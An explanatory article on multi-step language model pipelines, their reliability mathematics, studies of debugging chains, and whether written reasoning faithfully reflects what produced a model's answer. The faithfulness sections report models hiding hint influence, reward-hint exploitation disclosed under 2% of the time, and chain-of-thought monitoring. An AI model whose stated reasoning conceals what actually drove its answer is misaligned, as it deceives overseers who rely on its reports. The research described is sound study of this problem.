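# Multi-step language model pipelines: the common designs, how reliable they are, and how they can be inspected

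## The five common designs and where each can be checked

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and providers measure and price model use in tokens. A call is one request to a model and the text it returns. The model's context is all the text available to it during the call: the instructions, any documents in the request, and any earlier conversation the software sends again. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program copies text from the earlier call into the later one.

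Programmers often split a task over several model calls and copy text from one call to the next, instead of asking for the whole answer in one call. Such a system is called a pipeline, and the text passed between steps is called a handoff. Builders hope that each call will have an easier task and that a person or program can inspect the work before the next call.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. A tool is a program that the surrounding software runs at the model's request, such as one that queries a database or makes a payment. The model requests an action, the software adds the result to the model's context, and the model picks the next action. This repeats until the model finishes or hits a limit that the programmer set.

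### Better than what?

Studies that report gains from pipelines use different baselines. Some compare the pipeline with a single call, which receives the whole task and returns the whole answer. Others compare it with a single agent, which is one model that uses tools in a loop and keeps everything in one context. A pipeline that beats a single call may not beat a single agent.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) tested all three designs on GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the single call scored 66.2, a pipeline designed by a search program scored 83.1, and one agent that worked through the pipeline's steps in one long conversation scored 81.1. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the scores were 72.6, 78.8 and 78.8, in the same order. The steps helped on both tests, but giving each step a separate model instance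 added little or nothing. The single-call baseline also depends on the prompt, since one call instructed to reason step by step scored 78.9 on DROP.

Pipelines often do worse than a single agent with tools. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six multi-agent designs with one agent on 3,302 tasks, all using GPT-4.1. One design scored 3 points higher than the single agent overall, and the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower.

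Part of a pipeline's advantage can also come from making more calls, since calling a plain model many times and taking a vote over the answers beats calling it once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single pass. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline could also sample several answers.

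Some gains over a single call do look real. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 70 sets of sixteen linked maths problems, each needing the answer to an earlier one. With one call per set, the model got 65 of the 70 final answers right. A step-by-step version, which showed each call only the earlier results it needed and had a model check each answer, got all 70 right but used about two and a half times as many input tokens. The gain is five sets out of 70, and the experiment did not test a single agent with tools.

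### Four senses of "inspect"

People also recommend pipelines because they are easier to inspect. This can mean at least four things: being able to read an intermediate output, test it against a stated criterion with a procedure that returns pass or fail, have the system stop the run before anything irreversible happens, or trace a bad result to the step where the fault began.

A pipeline that allows one kind of inspection may not allow the others. A manager who receives the log after the bank has paid can read the whole record but can't stop the payment. A program can validate a date in an output that no person has read. A run can also pass every check and still end with a wrong result, in which case the trace (the stored record of prompts, outputs, tool uses and decisions) contains the evidence but doesn't identify the step that caused the error. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*,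 a guide for businesses, recommends fixed sequences to regulated firms because they leave clear audit trails. For systems of several agents, it advises recording how the agents interact as well as what each one did, because debugging is nearly impossible otherwise.

### The designs, with one refund request

The usual list of five designs comes from *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, published in December 2024 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It separates workflows, in which code sets the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note also titled *Building effective agents*, praised Schluntz and Zhang for defining "agent", since most people who use the word assume that everyone shares their meaning. All five designs count as workflows, although in the last one a model directs much of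 the process.

In an invented example, a customer emails a shop to say that the blender in order 4417 arrived cracked, and asks for the $60 back. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days. A single model call would produce a finished reply, and the shop could check only that reply. A single agent would look up the order, read the policy, issue the refund and reply to the customer. The shop could inspect or block each tool request, such as a payment above $100, but the model would decide which requests to make.

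In a sequential chain, code runs the calls in a fixed order, and each call receives the previous call's output. The first call extracts the order number, the fault and the sum from the email. The second compares those facts with the policy and writes a decision, and the third drafts the reply. The programmer can place a gate between any two calls to check the output and then pass it on, send it back or stop the run. Gates take little effort here because code can check whether order 4417 exists, whether the customer paid $60 for it, and whether the sums in the reply and the decision match. However, these checks can't detect that the first call left out the customer's admission of dropping the box.

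*Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (Monks, Harper and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of this sort for people who simulate queues. One model call turns a diagram into a written description, and a second turns the description into structured data. Software checks the data against a schema (a fixed specification of fields and types), and a loop sends faulty data back to the language model. Ordinary code then builds the simulation without using a language model. A modeller can correct the description before anything runs, and errors in reading the diagram show up separately from errors in the data.

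In a routing design, a classifier chooses which branch handles each input. For example, a shop's router might label a customer's email as a refund request, a technical problem or a general question, and code then passes the email to the prompt, tools or model for that label. The router can be a language model or a conventional classifier. Either way, the only output to check is a short label, and a shop with a few thousand labelled past emails can measure how often the router is right. The shop can also send doubtful cases to a person before any branch starts. An email that mentions both a fault and money can be misrouted. If the router labels it a technical problem, the customer receives only repair advice, even if every later step works correctly. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the same hazard in systems where a router passes messages between agents. A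 misrouted message makes the system fail silently, without crashing.

With parallel checks, several model calls run at the same time and code combines their results. The calls may do different parts of the job. For example, one drafts the reply while another screens the email for fraud. Anthropic reports that a separate screening call tends to do better than one call that must both screen and answer. Alternatively, several calls may answer the same question, such as "does the policy allow this refund?", and code counts the votes. A reviewer can read every result, and the natural place to stop and check is where the code combines them, but this works only if no branch has acted yet. If the drafting branch can also issue payments, the fraud warning may arrive after a payment has been made.

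In an evaluator loop, a generator drafts a reply and an evaluator either accepts it or returns feedback for another try, up to a limit on rounds that code enforces. In Anthropic's example, which uses support emails, the evaluator compares the draft with the product documentation, judges its tone, and confirms that it deals with every issue the customer raised. Every draft and verdict can be read. Verdicts are only as good as the evaluator's criteria, however, and an evaluator told only to "check that this is good" will approve nearly anything. The loop may also reach its limit without an accepted draft, so it needs a fallback, such as handing the email to a person.

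The remaining design is an orchestrator with workers. Suppose the email concerns three orders, a lost parcel and a double charge, a combination for which nobody wrote a chain. The orchestrator, a model, divides the problem at run time and gives the courier records to one worker, the payment history to another and the old correspondence to a third. Each worker has its own context, which multiplies the token cost, and returns a report. The orchestrator then combines the reports into a decision. A person can read the assignments and the reports. Tests are harder to prepare because the programmer does not know in advance which steps a run will contain, but code can still enforce rules that apply in every case, such as the payment cap. If the payments worker finds something that matters to the courier worker, the orchestrator has to notice it and pass it on. According to Anthropic, important details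 are often lost after several such handoffs.

| Design | What flows where | What picks the next step | What to read and test | Where to stop | What makes tracing hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential chain | Each output goes to the next call | Code | Facts, decision, reply | At any gate | An early omission that looks complete |
| Routing | The email goes to one branch | The router's label | The label, against past emails | Before the branch starts | Later steps work correctly on the wrong job |
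| Parallel checks | The email goes to several calls, results to a join | Code | Each result and the joined verdict | At the join, if no branch has acted | Several calls that share one mistake |
| Evaluator loop | Drafts go one way, feedback the other | The evaluator's verdict, up to a limit | Every draft and verdict | After any verdict | A vague criterion that passes everything |
| Orchestrator with workers | Assignments go out, reports come back | The orchestrator | Assignments, reports, tool requests | Before a worker starts or a tool acts | Details missing from the reports |

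### What a gate buys

The drawback of splitting a task is that every step can fail. Suppose the refund pipeline has five steps, each right 90% of the time, and failures are independent. All five steps then succeed in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of runs. In general, n independent steps with success rate p all succeed with probability pⁿ, an effect called compounding error.

Now put a gate after each step. Let c be the share of wrong outputs that it catches, here 80%, and f the share of right outputs that it rejects by mistake, here 5%. One attempt at a step can get through the gate in two ways:

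- right and accepted: p(1 − f) = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855
- wrong and accepted: (1 − p)(1 − c) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The gate therefore accepts s = 0.875 of attempts, and 0.855 / 0.875 = 97.7% of what it accepts is right.

If a rejection ends the run, all five gates must accept, which happens in 0.875⁵ = 51% of runs. Of those, 0.977⁵ = 89% are right throughout. If the software instead retries each rejected step until an output passes, every run finishes, and accuracy stays at 89% because an accepted output is equally likely to be right whichever attempt produced it. Each step takes an expected T = 1/s = 1.14 tries, where s = 0.875 is the chance that a gate accepts. This follows from T = 1 + (1 − s)T, since every step needs one try and starts over with probability 1 − s. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version, with several checks on each attempt.

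For 1,000 refund emails the three policies come out like this (the last column leaves out the cost of the checks):

| Policy | Right throughout | Finished with an error | Left for a person | Calls per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 590 | 410 | 0 | 5 |
| Stop on rejection | 457 | 56 | 487 | 3.9 |
| Retry on rejection | 891 | 109 | 0 | 5.7 |

Stopping produces fewer correct refunds than having no gate, but it also produces the fewest wrong ones, about half as many as retrying. The better policy depends on how much a wrong refund costs and whether the shop has anyone to handle the other 487 emails.

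Real systems cap the retries. With at most two tries per step, 92% of the example's runs finish, and with three, 99% do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that, with the generator and the check held fixed, retries raise the share of runs that finish but not their accuracy. By their formula, for all five steps to be right 95% of the time, at most about 1% of accepted outputs at each step can be wrong, assuming that no later step repairs an error. In the example, 2.3% of the outputs the gate accepts are wrong, so no number of retries will reach 95%.

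The formula changes when the evaluator edits the output instead of asking for a new one. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds two rates: r, the share of caught errors that the edit repairs, and b, the share of wrongly flagged steps that it damages. The step's success rate becomes p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr. With the gate above, an editor that repaired a quarter of the errors it caught and damaged half of the correct work it flagged would lower the step's success rate from 90% to 89.75%.

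Not every step needs its own check. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra carry out sixteen-step arithmetic chains, with a perfect checker written in code. A failed check sent the run back to the last good point. When a check counted as one model call, checking every four steps used the fewest calls of the plans they tried. When it counted as four calls, the best interval was eight steps, and when it counted as sixteen, the best interval was the whole chain.

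### Where independence fails

The product rule is exact, however the steps are linked, if "90%" means that a step is right nine times in ten *when everything before it was right*. But the 90% usually comes from another source, such as a test of each step on its own, and the product can then be too low or too high. If all five steps fail on the same illegible tenth of emails, 90% of runs succeed, not 59%. If the tests used tidy inputs and the real handoffs are messier, fewer than 59% succeed. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) also allows for error in both directions, but it attributes success rates below the product to cascades, in which one wrong assumption spoils everything after it. Cascades don't seem to explain a lower rate of fully correct runs, because a run with a cascade has already failed at its first error.

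Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives a useful but imperfect estimate of how often a whole chain succeeds. In a hospital workflow that *GraphFlow* (2026) describes, the health record system completed new orders in 97.08% of attempts, which implies that five such steps in a row would succeed 86% of the time. The same paper cautions that a shared outage can make several steps fail together, while retries and staff can recover others. Zhao and colleagues predicted from a step error of 4.9% that 44.8% of their unchecked sixteen-step chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did, a gap that chance could explain. However, the 4.9% was an average, and the error rate was much higher at some steps than at others.

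Retries work poorly on hard steps, because each retry gives the gate another chance to pass a wrong answer. Suppose the model is wrong on the same tenth of inputs every time it tries, and the gate has an independent 80% chance of catching each wrong attempt. With no cap on retries, a wrong answer eventually passes on every one of those inputs, and accuracy per step falls back to 90%, the same as without the gate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) raised this problem for unit tests and model judges. Both pass some wrong answers, so resampling until an answer passes does not guarantee that the answer is right.

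The share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on the generator's error rate as well as the gate's catch rate. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), public tests served as the gate and separate final tests graded the answers. For the model Gemma, the gate accepted 62 answers, 11 of them wrong, and rejected 56, all of them wrong. It caught 84% of the wrong answers, a higher rate than in the refund example, but 18% of the answers it accepted were still wrong because more than half of Gemma's attempts were wrong to begin with. For the other model, Ornith, 25 of 69 accepted answers were wrong. A stronger generator would make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often. A team that changes its model should therefore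 measure its gates again.

A second gate helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. In the five-step example, it would raise accuracy from 89% to almost 98% if its errors were independent of the first gate's, but not at all if it missed exactly the same errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the cases in between. The errors that get past one gate are disproportionately those that gates of that type tend to miss, so each further gate has a harder set to check. In Han's example, half of all answers start out right, each gate passes 30% of the wrong ones, and the verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Five gates then yield 95.3% accuracy, compared with 99.8% under the independence formula. Han recommends adding a check that fails for different reasons, using another model family or another source of evidence.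 In the blender example, that means looking up the payment record before asking the same model a second time whether the refund looks right.

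## A chain debugged by reading its steps: the placebo question

A gate catches only the faults that somebody thought to check for. A person who reads the text passing between two calls can notice other faults and correct the text before the next call uses it. Two early studies, one from Google and one from the research group Ought, relied on this kind of reading. Their models are several years old, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but their accounts of how people debug a chain are still useful.

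### Editing between the steps

In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) gave 20 people at a large software company two interfaces to LaMDA, a Google language model roughly equivalent to GPT-3. Sandbox was a single text box in which people typed a prompt, ran the model and edited the result. Chaining displayed a ready-made sequence of model calls and let people edit the prompt and output of each.

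Each participant did one of two writing tasks, once with each interface. In one task, participants turned blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly review with suggestions. The chain's first call listed the problems (such as too much text on the slides), the next suggested fixes for each, and the last wrote the review. In the other, they made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. That chain listed situations a traveller might face, wrote English sentences for each, and translated them.

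The researchers collected ratings on seven-point scales and logged the edits. They also had two people compare each participant's two results without knowing which interface had produced which. These judges preferred the Chaining result 85% and 80% of the time. Participants rated their control at 6.2 on average with the chain and 4.5 in the Sandbox, and they also found the chain more transparent. They took slightly longer with it, 14.6 minutes against 12.4, but chance could explain that difference.

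People reran the model without changing anything, hoping for a better output, 51% of the time in the Sandbox and 36% in the chain. When they did intervene, they corrected the model's text, instead of deleting it or writing their own, 41% of the time in the Sandbox and 77% in the chain.

Some of these corrections aren't possible when a single prompt produces the finished text. People making flashcards deleted irrelevant situations, such as education, before the model wrote sentences about them. Some participants kept an intermediate result they liked while they changed a later step. Four participants turned the model's randomness up for brainstorming and down for translation, which nobody did in the Sandbox. A determined Sandbox user could run the steps by hand. One participant tried this, but put everything into one growing prompt and became nervous about editing any of it.

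None of this establishes that reading the steps improved the results. No group used a chain with its intermediate outputs hidden, so the chain might have produced better text even if nobody had edited them. Wu and colleagues also designed both chains, for tasks they expected chains to help with. They had no held-out tasks, and they didn't plant errors and count how many people found them. Their evidence about debugging comes from the logs and participants' remarks. Nine participants found the chain more complex and harder to learn, and four had trouble seeing how an edit would affect the final result.

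### Finding the missing placebo

Ought built Elicit, a tool that answers questions about research papers, such as whether a clinical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. A placebo imitates the treatment without its active ingredient, so that participants can't tell which they are getting. Readers need to know about the placebo to judge how far to trust a trial's result.

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) started from Elicit's existing method, a short chain. A ranking model picked the paragraph it ranked most relevant, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered from that paragraph alone. The method correctly identified whether there was a placebo for 71% of 48 trials, and correctly described the placebo for 25% of 20 trials.

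The developers recorded each run with their own program, the Interactive Composition Explorer, which lists every call and displays its prompt, inputs and output. The record shows what the model wrote at each step, which may not be what produced its answer. When an answer was wrong, the developers could check whether the selected paragraph contained the missing fact. If it did, the answering step was at fault, and if not, the selection step was.

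One failure concerned a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis. The selected paragraph reported the trial's secondary outcomes and mentioned the placebo group only in passing. Another paragraph in the paper stated that this group had received 5% dextrose in water. Changing the answering prompt could not have fixed the error, because the selected paragraph did not contain that information.

The other failures were similar. All 14 misclassified trials had used a placebo, and in all 14 the selection step had missed the clearest statement of it. In ten, the selected text contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, the selected text mentioned a placebo, but the answering step still did not conclude that the trial had used one.

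The developers therefore stopped relying on one paragraph. Their new chain approaches the yes-or-no question by two routes:

- **Trial arms** (the groups that receive different treatments). The model compares paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant ones, lists the arms and describes each. It then decides whether any arm looks like a placebo and whether participants could tell which arm they were in.
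- **Paragraphs.** The model reads each paragraph separately and judges whether it points to a placebo. A fixed rule combines the judgements.

The chain answers yes if either route answers yes and the other doesn't contradict it. To describe the placebo, it ranks the paragraphs again and has the model answer from several of them together. Classification accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, and description accuracy from 25% to 65%.

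The traces also showed that the route through the trial arms contributed almost nothing, although the developers had thought it helped. This route imitated how they read a paper themselves. In their published example, a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, the model correctly identified the placebo arm. It then decided that participants could tell which arm they were in, although the bottles were identical, so the route returned "unclear". The final answer was right only because the other route had found the paragraph about the bottles. The same thing happened whenever the model identified a placebo on the arms route. A developer who looked only at the final scores might have credited both routes.

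### The other repairs

Reppert and colleagues also built a chain that names the experiments in a paper, lists the arms of each, and reports how well participants in each arm kept to the treatment, which is called adherence. The starting method gave wrong answers about adherence in 64 of 135 cases. In 51 of those, it answered that the paper didn't mention adherence when the paper did, and each time the selection step had missed the passage.

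To see how much they could gain by improving passage selection, the developers gave the answering step the correct passages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, which was roughly the most that fixing selection alone could achieve. The remaining 23% of answers were wrong for some other reason.

The new selection step asks the model the question once for each paragraph and measures the probability the model assigns to the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt." The score is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t), where t is the number of tokens. A low score suggests that the paragraph contains an answer, so the chain keeps it. The share of relevant paragraphs that the chain found rose from 9% to 76%, and accuracy on adherence rose to 61%.

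The traces then showed that the answering step often left out numbers the experts had included. Adding worked examples to its prompt raised accuracy to 70%. Other sensible repairs made the results worse. For example, adding a step that reread the selected paragraphs and discarded unneeded ones lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%.

| Task | Answers scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
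| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Name the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Name the trial arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe adherence in each arm | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

For the last row, the developers took the chain from the adherence task and ran it on QASPER, a public set of questions, with worked examples from QASPER.

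### How far to trust the gains

Reppert and colleagues may have used their test sets during development, although they describe these sets as held out. They diagnose 14 classification failures, the same number that 71% accuracy on the 48 test trials implies. The counts also match for placebo descriptions (15 failures out of 20) and for adherence (64 out of 135). If the developers studied these failures before choosing their repairs, the final scores are probably too high. They also scored several versions on the same test questions and took the best one, and they corrected reference answers when they noticed mistakes during evaluation. These problems affect the QASPER result least, because the developers had designed the chain for a different kind of paper.

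The gain in classification is less impressive because a plain word search for terms such as "open-label" and "placebo", with no language model, classified 94% of trials correctly. The word search described only 10% of the placebos correctly, so the evidence for the elaborate placebo chain comes mainly from 20 descriptions, of which the chain got 13 right. A single model call that received as much of the paper as would fit got six right, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

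That single call was also limited by the model, which could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its own answer. Most trial papers are longer than that. Reppert and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better use of long texts. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so a chain built today might improve much less on a single call.

In more recent tests, splitting a task has sometimes made results worse. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), models wrote code for a data analysis from either one prompt with all the instructions or a series of smaller prompts. The single prompt tended to produce the full set of output files more often. Gemini Flash 3 produced the full set in 100% of runs with the single prompt and in none with the series. Every split run failed at the second step because the code mishandled a file path. That fault looks easy to find and repair, so the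 result is stronger evidence against undebugged chains than against chains in general.

### Whether visible steps help people find errors

Neither early study timed people as they looked for errors with and without visible steps. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have timed people finding the same errors in a split and an unsplit version of one task either, though several recent experiments come close.

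*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) did split a task, but measured accuracy, not speed. In the study, 233 people checked ten factual claims with help from an AI that was wrong about three of them. People who judged each claim whole and then saw the AI's verdict were right 71% of the time, compared with 66% for those who first worked through three smaller claims. On the three claims the AI got wrong, both groups were right about 34% of the time.

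Another group judged each claim as a whole but saw the AI's steps alongside its verdict. When people in this group started with the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer only 47% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the verdict alone. The visible steps seem to have made wrong advice more persuasive.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) did measure time. In the study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent with planted errors, checking its work either partway through or only at the end. Checking partway cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds. People could open the agent's steps in both conditions, so the gain came from stopping earlier, not from seeing the steps.

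The time saved by checking partway depended on where the error was. In the shopping task, each step took 20 seconds. Suppose the second of eight steps goes wrong. With a check only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, for 15 in all, or 300 seconds. With a check after the fourth step, it redoes three, for 11 in all, or 220 seconds. If the last step goes wrong, the early check saves nothing. In the experiment, checking partway cut the time by about 29% when errors came early and increased it by 4.5% when they came late.

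A chain can also make a fault quicker to fix once somebody has found it. In *CohortFlow (2026)*, a system for selecting groups of patients for research, a local correction to a finished run took 17.1 seconds on average, compared with 48.6 seconds for regenerating everything. However, these times count only the computer's work, and the local correction used slightly more tokens.

Other researchers have kept the steps but changed how they present them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people located the exact faulty step 85% of the time with an interactive graph and 66% with plain text, with no significant difference in speed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants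 found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

In an earlier test by the same team, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, likewise found that a graph of an agent's finished run helped 20 people detect errors, but mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. Ought's developers had the correct answers throughout, so they knew which runs had failed before they opened a trace, whereas someone using a chain on a new paper has to notice the error first.

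## Whether written steps reveal what produced the answer

Ought's developers could trace a missing placebo to the selection step because the answering step had only the selected paragraph to work from. Written steps don't always explain an answer this well. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example from an earlier study of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Researchers asked the model whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It favoured the woman and cited her problem-solving skills. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it favoured the 54-year-old, now a woman, and cited her age and experience. Across 100 trials, the explanations never gave gender as a reason.

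A written step is faithful if the answer depends on it in the way it appears to. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) splits this into three conditions. Let P be the prompt, C the reasoning the model writes before it answers (often called its chain of thought), and A the answer.

- The reasoning is *sufficient* if it settles the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H measures how uncertain the answer remains for somebody who has read the reasoning.
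- It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost nothing for somebody who already has the reasoning. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the extra information the prompt gives about the answer.
- It is *necessary* if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning can meet one condition and fail another. The nursing explanations are incomplete because they leave out the candidates' genders, which help to predict the choice. Reading a transcript is not enough to establish necessity, which requires altering the reasoning and running the model again.

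### The argument for separate calls

In a single call, the model can write out some reasoning and still base its answer directly on the prompt. A pipeline can prevent this by giving the last call only the handoff. The original prompt can then affect the answer only through the handoff, so I(P; A | C) is exactly zero when C is the handoff. In the refund chain, suppose the customer's email contains a threat to sue. The call that drafts the reply receives only the decision, so the threat can't influence the reply unless it influenced the decision.

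The argument fails if the later call can also see the original material. Giving calls different roles does not prevent this access. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) warns that agents with separate roles often exchange long stretches of conversation, which can carry irrelevant or outdated material. The pipeline it describes starts every call with an empty history and passes on only selected symbolic results.

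Agents that can see the evidence for themselves may give little weight to the judgement handed to them. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had agents judge 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns. They shifted one agent's judgement by showing it ten slanted social media comments, then passed that judgement down a chain. By the third agent, more than half of the shift had disappeared. Agents discounted a judgement more heavily the further it was from their own reading of the evidence. This helped against manipulation, but it also means that someone reading the handoffs can't assume the last agent relied on them.

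A model can also draw on what it learned in training. If a handoff names two bands and gives the years they formed, the next call may ignore the years and answer from memory. It could not do that if the handoff contained only the years.

### Testing separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested the argument on an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four public sets. One question asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model answered under three conditions:

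- Step-by-step reasoning: the model reasoned in ordinary prose and then answered, all in one context.
- Decomposition in one context: the model wrote a subquestion ("When was the band The Shins formed?"), answered it, went on to the next, and finally answered the original question.
- Factored decomposition: one call listed the subquestions, and a fresh call answered each without seeing the original question. The model then revised the list using those answers, and the process repeated until it had enough information. A final call received the subquestions with their answers and chose an option.

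The researchers tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each step and checking whether the model still gave the same answer. They plotted the share of unchanged answers against the share of reasoning supplied. The truncation score is the area between that curve and a line at 100%, so a higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning. In a second test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step, regenerated the steps after it, and counted how often the answer changed.

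Two further tests introduced a bias. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the other, every worked example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer. The researchers found essentially no mention of either bias in the samples of reasoning they read, so they treated a fall in accuracy as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

| Measure | Step-by-step reasoning | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
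|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change, wrong answer suggested (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change, examples all "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

The middle column separates the effect of writing subquestions from the effect of separate contexts. On inserted mistakes, subquestions alone account for 19 of the 24 points between the first and last columns. On truncation, nearly all of the gain came from separate contexts. Separate contexts also made the biggest difference when the user suggested a wrong answer. This was expected from the argument, because the calls that answered the subquestions normally never saw the suggestion. The last row shows no clear difference between the conditions, and the researchers attributed the small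 gain to noise.

Factored decomposition was less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, partly because some subquestions made no sense without the original question. But when the prompt included a wrong suggestion, factored decomposition was more accurate, at about 73% versus 65%.

The final call in the experiment saw the original question again, so this is not a clean test of a call that sees only the handoff. The final call could still ignore the subanswers, and it seems to have done so often. The researchers judged that more than two-thirds of the altered reasoning samples contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but only a third of the answers changed, even with separate contexts. The test may also understate faithfulness, since a model that corrected the mistake in its later steps would count as unaffected.

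Radhakrishnan and colleagues discounted one result that seemed to favour separate contexts. Users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. With factored decomposition, 14.7% of answers disagreed with the user's view, compared with 4.7% for step-by-step reasoning. If the user's views had no effect on the answers, about half would disagree. But the step-by-step reasoning explicitly discussed the user's views, so their influence was visible. Factored decomposition probably agreed less often because its subquestions failed to convey who the user was, so it may have looked less biased only because it lost information.

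### Newer measurements

In most recent tests of faithfulness, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that favours one option, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer to that option, and count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), that study found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both early reasoning models (models trained to write out long reasoning before answering). When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

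Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. The kind of hint mattered more, with a rate of 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key and 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

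These rates depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the reasoning. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Young's main figures come from a single model acting as judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall. For hints in which a professor recommends an answer, the single judge gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor as acknowledgement, whereas the judge looked for signs that the answer had depended on the recommendation.

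Other studies from 2026 also found large differences between models. Jia and colleagues measured 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Luo and colleagues, who used passing remarks such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" as hints, found only 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions without planted hints, although reasoning models generally did better than others.

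Written reasoning can be useful to an overseer even when it isn't perfectly faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how much an observer can learn from such reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results from tests of this kind. A second model reads what Astra wrote and judges, for example, whether a planted hint influenced the answer. The second model does substantially better when it sees the reasoning than when it sees only the actions and final output.

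However, Astra's reasoning was less revealing at most lengths than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. In two test settings, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. The planted change shifted Astra's answers in these settings, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In one of them, which involved a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

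### What happens inside each call

A pipeline has the same problem at every step. In the refund chain, the second call reads the facts and writes "approve, damaged within 30 days". The third call writes the reply without seeing the email, so the shop can be fairly confident that the reply is based on that decision. But the shop can't tell whether the stated reason is why the second call approved the refund. The call may have applied the policy, or it may have responded to something else in its input, such as the customer's name.

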